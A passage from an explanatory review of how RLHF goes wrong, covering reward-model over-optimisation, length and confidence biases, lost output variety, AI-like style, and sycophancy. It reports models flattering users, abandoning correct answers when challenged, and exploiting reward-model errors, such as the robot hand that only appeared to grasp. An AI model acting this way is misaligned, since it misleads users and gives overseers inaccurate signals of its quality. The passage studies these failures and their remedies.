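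On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user's error scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and across the benchmarks, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that approval training can make models more truthful overall. But optimising for this reward would still do harm on the many prompts where agreement scored higher.

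Next, the researchers divided the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N to responses from a different model, this time without telling it whether to agree. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. The same model also agreed with users more after RLHF than before, though this comparison covered only one pair of models.

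The best-of-N result is less surprising than it may look, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and then to pick the winners. If it scores agreement higher, selecting by its scores should produce more agreement almost by definition. But the test adds evidence that a tilt measured on one model's artificial responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. A developer could therefore check a reward model for such a tilt before training on it. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase.

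The 30–40% figure is less secure. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone or length as well as in whether they agreed, and the researchers did not control for either. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no error to correct. The reward models were also small, at about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The study measured reward models' scores and collected no new verdicts from raters, so it does not show whether the tilt came from the raters or from mistakes in learning their preferences.

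The theorems describe an idealised process. The policy result assumes that optimisation reaches the exact solution, whereas real training adjusts a network of limited capacity step by step and stops when the developer chooses. The result about raters assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Shapira and colleagues show that if the raters' verdicts do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a bias towards agreement guarantees a higher reward for agreement only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's error. They also construct a small case in which raters are biased towards agreement but the fitted reward is biased against it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common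 during reinforcement learning.

### Two sources of error

A learned reward can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what raters would choose, or because the raters misjudge the text. Both kinds of error occurred in Christiano and colleagues' early experiments. Errors in the reward model led to endless rallies in Pong, and a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object because raters mistook the appearance for a real grasp.

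In principle, a developer can tell the reward model's errors from the raters' own by showing the trained policy's responses to new raters. If the new raters dislike responses that the reward model scored highly, the reward model has predicted their judgement wrongly. If they approve of the responses but a careful check finds the responses wrong, the raters have misjudged the text. The distinction matters because more preference data can reduce the reward model's errors in predicting raters, but it reproduces the raters' own errors.

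### When the reward model misjudges raters

A reward model can predict verdicts well on the comparisons it learned from and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistical point of view, explains that the developer estimates the reward from data and then optimises against the estimate. Optimisation changes which responses the policy writes, and the estimate may be unreliable for the new ones. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

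The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human verdicts, so the researchers replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's score as well.

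At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score went on rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. Both must be fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point loses the entire gain. The researchers chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted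 after seeing all the results.

Gao and colleagues suggest that two effects are at work, one of which is ordinary noise. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus a random error that varies as much from response to response as the gold reward does. Choosing responses with a high learned reward then selects partly for positive errors, and only half of the apparent improvement is real. Noise of this kind exaggerates the improvement, but the gold reward would still keep rising.

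The gold score falls only if the reward model relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had inadvertently learned to score responses with apologies highly. Apologies may well have accompanied good answers in the comparisons that raters saw, for instance when the model had just made a mistake. If a policy apologises in every response, its responses no longer resemble those comparisons, but the reward model still scores them highly.

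In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and those trained on more data were less prone to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the policy larger hardly changed the point at which the gold score peaked, although the experiments covered only two policy sizes. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, so choosing β meant choosing a point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

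Their curve also gives a rough estimate of the value of fresh comparisons. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new verdicts at each stage, the final gain increases by b · d · log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption. The estimate supports Christiano and colleagues' earlier conclusion that feedback needs to continue during training, though each additional stage helps less than the one before.

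Some developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy still learns an implicit reward from a limited set of comparisons, and can still exploit that reward's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to reference answers. This rate rose and then fell, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning described the pattern well.

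The 2022 results left it unclear how much a larger preference dataset would help. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the attainable improvement grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory treats training as picking the best from a large set of responses whose quality follows a bell curve. Exceptional responses are rare, so each further improvement requires many more comparisons. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the attainable improvement by only about 41%. The theory also implies that developers should increase the allowed KL divergence as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

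To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its verdicts. For each small model, they found the best gold score that best-of-N could reach, with N up to 8,192. The predicted square-root curve explained about 99% of the variation for their smallest model, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted that model almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that returns diminish sharply. The pattern persisted when they randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

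The theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from one response to another, so it is somewhat surprising that the curve fits them so well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, and did no reinforcement learning. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

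### When raters misjudge the text

None of these experiments could detect raters' mistakes, because the gold model's score counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a separate source of over-optimisation, in which people choose options that only appear to match what they want. Their example is the simulated robot hand. The original gold model had learned from raters' verdicts, so a policy could have reached a high gold score by giving convincing but false answers.

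In the muscle example, more data would make the outcome worse. Suppose again that raters prefer the agreeing answer by 62 to 38. With 25 independent comparisons, there is about a one in ten chance that most of them favour the correction by luck, and a reward model fitted to them would then favour it too. With 1,000 comparisons, that chance is practically zero. The larger dataset reflects the raters' preferences more accurately, so the reward model trained on it more reliably rewards the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues' assumption of unlimited data isolates the raters' bias by removing the reward model's sampling errors.

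The same applies to the other remedies for over-optimisation. A larger reward model predicts raters' approval more accurately, and fresh comparisons keep it accurate as the policy changes, including where raters approve of an error. In the robot hand example, raters watching from the same camera angle would have kept approving the false grasp. A stronger KL penalty limits the damage from both kinds of error, but it also reduces the improvement on questions that raters judge correctly.

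## Length, confident wording and sameness

A rater who cannot easily check an answer can still tell how long it is, how sure it sounds and how smoothly it reads. These features often accompany good answers, so raters and reward models can come to rely on them. Training magnifies even a slight preference. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the reward gap is log(55/45), or 0.2. At β = 0.125, a policy that initially wrote long and short answers equally often would write the long one 83% of the time after training.

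### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained summaries succeeded partly because of their length, and later work found the same pattern more widely. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of how reward models learn to rely on surface features, cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that longer responses tend to win in preference data. In Singhal and colleagues' training runs, most of the rise in the learned reward came from longer responses, and a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Formatting can have a similar effect. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites a study of bold text and emoji in which subtle differences in the training preferences substantially changed the model's behaviour.

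Some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one leaves out. But *Diverging Preferences* found that length was the most common reason for raters to disagree, so a policy trained on the majority's choice gives long answers to many people who prefer short ones. A policy can also lengthen its answers by padding them, which is much easier than adding useful detail.

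Evaluators can correct for length after collecting the verdicts. One method is length-controlled scoring, mentioned in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026). Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 because LLM judges prefer longer answers. The evaluator estimates how much a difference in length shifts the verdicts, then calculates how often each model would win if their answers were equally long. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's extra length accounts for 0.3 of that 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Arena introduced a similar adjustment for length and formatting in 2024.

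If A's answers are longer because they are more thorough, correcting for length removes some of the credit that A deserves. The verdicts alone cannot show how much of the preference for length is a preference for thoroughness.

Developers can also change the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes adding pairs in which a response with an exaggerated surface feature loses, so that the reward model can no longer use that feature to predict the winner. Developers have to know in advance which features to test and be confident that those features don't make the answers better.

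The problem remains when language models replace human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of small open models judge pairs of short stories at each stage of the models' training. Later training made the models more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied what an overall quality score leaves out. One group of crowd workers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it by much less.

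The workers who marked errors had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from their general impression of a response. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response written for a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but didn't affect whether its claims were true, yet the workers marked more factual errors in these responses.

To test the effect of wording, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter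 and made fewer claims.

The researchers also varied the complexity of the language, which mattered less. They counted fewer factual errors in complex text, but the workers' estimates hardly changed.

Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show how much raters reward assertiveness. The comparison of errors is more informative because the researchers controlled the wording. However, they supplied the reference judgements themselves and knew what they expected to find. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison.

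A reward model can come to favour confidence even when raters make no mistakes. Casper and colleagues point out that if a model's confident answers are usually its correct ones, the reward model can learn that sounding confident is good. The policy can then earn a higher reward by sounding confident about everything.

Training on a preference for confident wording would damage the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Suppose that a model hedges on 10% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, which gives readers a useful warning. Raters who can't check the answers prefer the version without the hedge 60% of the time for both kinds of question. After training at β = 0.125, the model hedges on only 0.4% of the easy questions and 14% of the hard ones, so readers get no warning on most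 of the hard questions.

There is suggestive evidence that this happens in practice. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, but much less so after the later stages of training. That result concerns the probabilities the model gave to the options, not its wording, and the later stages included more than human comparisons. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters scored equally highly. They call this evidence preliminary, because only one of their models clearly had this kind of training and it differed from the others in many other ways.

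Approval training can also produce too much hedging, as it did in InstructGPT when raters were instructed to reward humility. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) still lists hedging among the recognisable habits of post-trained models. A model that hedges out of habit may be as poorly calibrated as one that never hedges, because the reader cannot tell which hedges to take seriously.

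Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, more examples and knowledgeable raters would partly correct the bias. Where the developer knows the right answers, they can also have the model give a probability that its answer is right, and penalise the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it always gives a probability of 70%, and 0.30 if it always gives 100%. The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability is accurate, whereas a rater who cannot check the answer may give the highest marks to one that sounds certain.

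### Familiar wording

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and are more inclined to believe it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters therefore prefer typical text, and that this preference, which they call typicality bias, makes trained models repetitive. In one of their examples, a model answers five separate requests for a joke about coffee with the same pun about getting mugged.

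A base model assigns high probability to text that resembles what people usually write, so Zhang and colleagues use its probabilities to measure typicality. They model the reward as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y | x)

Here r_true is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. To find the effect on the trained policy, they put this reward into the exact solution for KL-penalised training, with the base model as the starting point:

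π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_base(y | x))

The last factor equals π_base(y | x) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally good, the quality term cancels out, and each response's share depends only on its original probability raised to the power γ. When there is no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the shares stay the same. Any bias raises γ above 1, so the most probable responses gain at the expense of the rest.

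Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 64, 27, 8 and 1%. The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 30% to 49%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the probability of the most likely joke rises to 87%. This happens even if raters find all four jokes equally funny, because they favour the more familiar joke when jokes are otherwise tied.

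To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to score higher for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response's predicted chance of scoring higher for helpfulness rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other collections, a base model assigned the preferred response a higher probability in about 52–62% of pairs, although in one of these GPT-4 had chosen the preferred responses.

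These results show that raters' choices correlate with typical wording, but the cause is less certain. Zhang and colleagues matched the responses on correctness but not on other qualities such as clarity. A muddled response is probably both less likely under a base model and less helpful, so some of α may reflect real differences in quality.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses that are all n tokens long, the average is the total divided by n, so γ should be 1 + α/(nβ). If each of the four jokes is 20 tokens long, the values of α and β that gave a γ of 3 now give only 1.1, and the jokes end up at about 41, 30, 19 and 9%. The developer would need a β 20 times smaller to get back to 3, and smaller still for a story of several hundred tokens. The derivation therefore explains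 how a taste for familiar text could narrow a model's output, but the measured values of α do not show that the effect is large.

Nik Khah and Bahreini had models from successive training stages write short stories, and measured how surprising the stories were to an unrelated base model. Fine-tuning on written examples made the stories about 9% less surprising per token in one model family and 25% in the other. Training on preference comparisons then made them slightly more surprising again. This is partial evidence against a strong preference for generally typical text in those comparisons, which should have made the stories less surprising at this stage. However, the stories did become increasingly unsurprising to each family's own fully trained model, so the comparisons may have moved them towards a style particular to that family.

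The researchers also tested whether training increased the models' own preference for predictable stories. They asked the models which of two stories was better, and no trained model's preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Evidently, a model's writing can become more predictable without much change in which stories it prefers as a judge.

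### Where models lose variety

Typicality bias acts through preference data, so it cannot explain a loss of variety before preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models. They collected 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning.

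The Think models learned to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models learned to answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Last came reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The RL-Zero models went through only reinforcement learning. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' results for poems by Tulu 3, another open model family, which they measured in a similar way.

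| Models | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Tulu 3, poems | −54% | −22% | not given | 24% after DPO | Zhang and colleagues |

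All changes are percentages of the base model's variety. In each case with supervised fine-tuning, that stage removed more variety than DPO did, although DPO removed about half of the variety remaining in Tulu 3. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study with a different result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explains much of the difference. Only two other language models wrote the examples for the Think models, while the Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the variety it had lost.

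The training stage at which variety disappears is imperfect evidence of whether human judgements caused the loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, wrote some of the Instruct examples. A model that imitates them may pick up their raters' preferences without being trained on any comparisons. A GPT model also judged some of the comparisons used in DPO, so a loss of variety at that stage may not come from human raters.

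Some loss of variety is also desirable, because a model that stops giving wrong answers has fewer kinds of answer left. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 7 completely different ones, and this fell to between 2 and 3 for the finished Think and Instruct models. An LLM judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished models are therefore the better choice for a single story, but perhaps not for a set of 16 different ones.

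Fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two answers to the same question match when both come from a model and when both come from people. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models typically gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four were close to the human rate. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the solutions were. Some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

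This remedy needs a large collection of human responses with the right amount of variety. A survey provides one, but developers rarely have hundreds of good human answers to the same everyday request. The study did not include preference training, so it does not show whether the restored variety would survive it.

### Recovering variety with prompts

Users can recover some variety by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend a method they call verbalized sampling, which is to ask once for five responses with their probabilities instead of asking five times for one response. They reason that a model whose output has narrowed returns its most typical answer, and the most typical answer to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, the method multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1. In poems by Tulu 3 after DPO, it restored variety to about two thirds of the base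 model's level.

People also noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary requests and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Asking for a list of five jokes scored 2.93, so asking for probabilities as well added little. It helped more with poems, which scored 1.90 for ordinary requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for verbalized sampling.

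The method's basic version lowered the quality of the writing, especially for smaller models, though more elaborate versions improved quality in larger ones. Variety is useful only if the additional answers are good. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as they could to real users' requests. The best model overall gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50 but reached only 24% of the highest possible score, which also counted the quality of each answer. It was one of the smallest models, with about a billion parameters. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised the score to 33%, and a program trained to predict the best model reached 26%.

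Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone, but they tested only one such change, which was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered. This left variety about the same and made the models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a better-chosen prompt can recover a good deal of the missing variety, so at least some of it is still in the model.

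### The AI-like style

Models also sound like one another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes names that particular models reuse across stories, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote three stories from the opening words "Without a goodbye", and each began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold.

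Anand and colleagues tested whether this recognisable style comes from the training that follows text prediction. They took the openings of human-written news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and had base models and their finished counterparts continue them at about the same length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The finished models' texts also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of writing from before 2023.

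The size of the gap may partly depend on how the models were tested. The detectors' developers probably trained them mainly on text from finished assistants, which would make base models harder to detect whatever their style. The two kinds of model also received differently formatted prompts. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same format, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the finished models than for the base models.

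They then looked for the style inside the models. They averaged the internal activity of each finished model and its base model during writing, and took the difference between the two averages. Removing the component along that difference from the finished model's activity as it wrote cut Pangram's detection rate by more than 70 points for seven of 11 models. The resulting text was often plainer. One model wrote that the rain came down hard instead of describing a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds". An LLM judge found these texts less fluent and relevant than the finished models' usual writing but better than the base models', so the removed component affected some useful skills as well as style.

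The comparison between base and finished models covers all the training in between, and Anand and colleagues say they cannot attribute the style to any one part of it. Their results by stage are hard to interpret. In Tulu 3, removing the component reduced detection most after supervised fine-tuning and much less after DPO. But this measures how easily the style can be removed, not how much of it is present, and Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tulu model's texts. In Olmo 3, the same procedure often increased detection after supervised fine-tuning.

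Juzek and Ward tested the role of raters more directly. They had the base and finished versions of a small Llama model continue thousands of medical abstracts, and looked for words that the finished version used more often, such as "underscore", which it used about 29 times as often. They then created 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because developers often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding careless participants, they had about 4,000 verdicts, 52.4% of which favoured the abstract with more of these words.

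This is weak evidence that raters like the words. The main statistical test treats all 4,000 verdicts as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The result is only about 1.5 of that analysis's standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet abstracts with more of these words won only 46.6% of the time when they contained it. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found no significant preference for such words in general, and some dislike of abstracts featuring "delve".

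Even if the 52.4% figure is right, it seems too small to explain the change by itself. At β = 0.125, it would roughly double the odds of the wordier abstract, which is far short of a 29-fold increase in one word. Stronger optimisation could produce a larger increase, but so could training on written examples. Juzek and Ward assumed that this training does not contribute to the overused words, which looks doubtful now that later studies have found large changes in style and variety at that stage.

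A reward model could also favour an AI-like style that raters do not care about. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give higher scores to text that is more typical of one language model than of others. Popular preference datasets contain many responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward a recognisable style that happened to accompany the winning answers. To separate the effect of the written examples from that of the raters' verdicts, researchers would need to train the same base model several times, changing only the examples in some runs and only the verdicts in others.

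## Agreement with the user

A rater who knows nothing about a subject can still see whether an answer agrees with the user. If raters favour agreement even slightly, training can magnify that preference. This is the usual explanation for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or praises the user when it should correct or doubt them. The evidence supports a weaker version. Raters favour agreement in some kinds of conversation, but often because the user is right, and models also pick up sycophancy from other parts of their training.

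### When agreement is a fault

The simplest way to measure sycophancy is to count how often a model agrees with the user, but this treats agreement with a correct user as a failure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that current research does not test whether people perceive a model's responses as sycophantic.

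Warmth makes sycophancy harder to measure. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark built on requests for personal advice, flags replies that acknowledge the user's feelings, hedge, or accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) argues that this counts warmth itself as sycophancy. It reports a test of cold replies written to minimise all three ELEPHANT scores. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether a reply validates the user appropriately.

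*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. A model is sycophantic if it endorses what users say about the world, their wishes or themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or push back. In one example, a landlord ignored black mould until the tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A good reply can sympathise with the tenant and suggest an honest review, but it should object to the fake accounts.

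An LLM judge applies this definition. It first labels the user's claim as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. It then gives the response a whole-number agreeability score from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Whether the agreement was inappropriate depends on both the label and the score. The judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 responses. In all 24 mismatches it flagged a response that the majority had accepted, so it probably overstates how common sycophancy is.

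### The case from 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first broad evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy. The study tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. More of these changes were from right to wrong than the reverse. The models are long out of date, but the study's analysis of raters is still relevant.

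The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was better written and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that the raters' choices imply for that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference split into named parts. It predicted 71.3% of new verdicts correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

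No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped a response win. Even a preference of 56 to 44 would raise agreement from 30% to 75% at β = 0.125.

However, the feature covered the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. Someone who says they are vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes, and a rater who rewards this is not rewarding sycophancy. The analysis therefore shows that raters like responses that fit the user, but it does not show which responses they prefer when the user is wrong.

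Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When they used its scores to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another Claude model, that model became less likely to adopt users' mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy, including biased feedback, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

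In a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model to compare a persuasive answer that agreed with each one against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The agreeing answer scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure partly reflects a preference for detail, because the bare corrections gave no reasons. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

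Crowd workers without internet access compared answers that agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why. They mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Finally, the researchers drew 4,096 responses from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the response that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always choosing a truthful response when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic response higher than an available truthful one.

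### Three preference datasets

If raters generally reward flattery, the responses they choose should be more agreeable than the ones they reject, especially when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of the public comparison site. In Community Alignment, paid raters in five countries picked the best of four responses.

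The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap on invalid moral and interpersonal claims |
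|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. On valid factual claims, the gap in agreement between preferred and rejected responses was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For inappropriate agreement alone, the gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also 0.7 to 4.1 points less likely to challenge a user who was right, so part of the apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of mistaken corrections.

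Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal claims is much more worrying. These users apparently preferred to be told they were right about a quarrel or a moral question when they were wrong. But when a user made an invalid claim and seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, so the less agreeable response won slightly more often.

The overall gaps look small partly because they include ties, where both responses are equally agreeable and raters have no chance to reward agreement. When one response was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. When the judge flagged only one response as inappropriate agreement, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These percentages are not far from the 62% in the muscle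 example, but they are not adjusted for length or other qualities, so raters may have chosen some of the flagged responses for other reasons.

The gaps also depend on an LLM judge. Two other judge models found gaps in the same direction on all three datasets, but they often disagreed with the first about whether agreement in an individual response was inappropriate (kappa between 0.39 and 0.52). Random mistakes by a judge make real gaps look smaller. The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain because the minimum group size was only a little over 100 pairs. In a group that small, chance could easily produce a gap of −2.3 points but would be very unlikely to produce one of 23.4 points.

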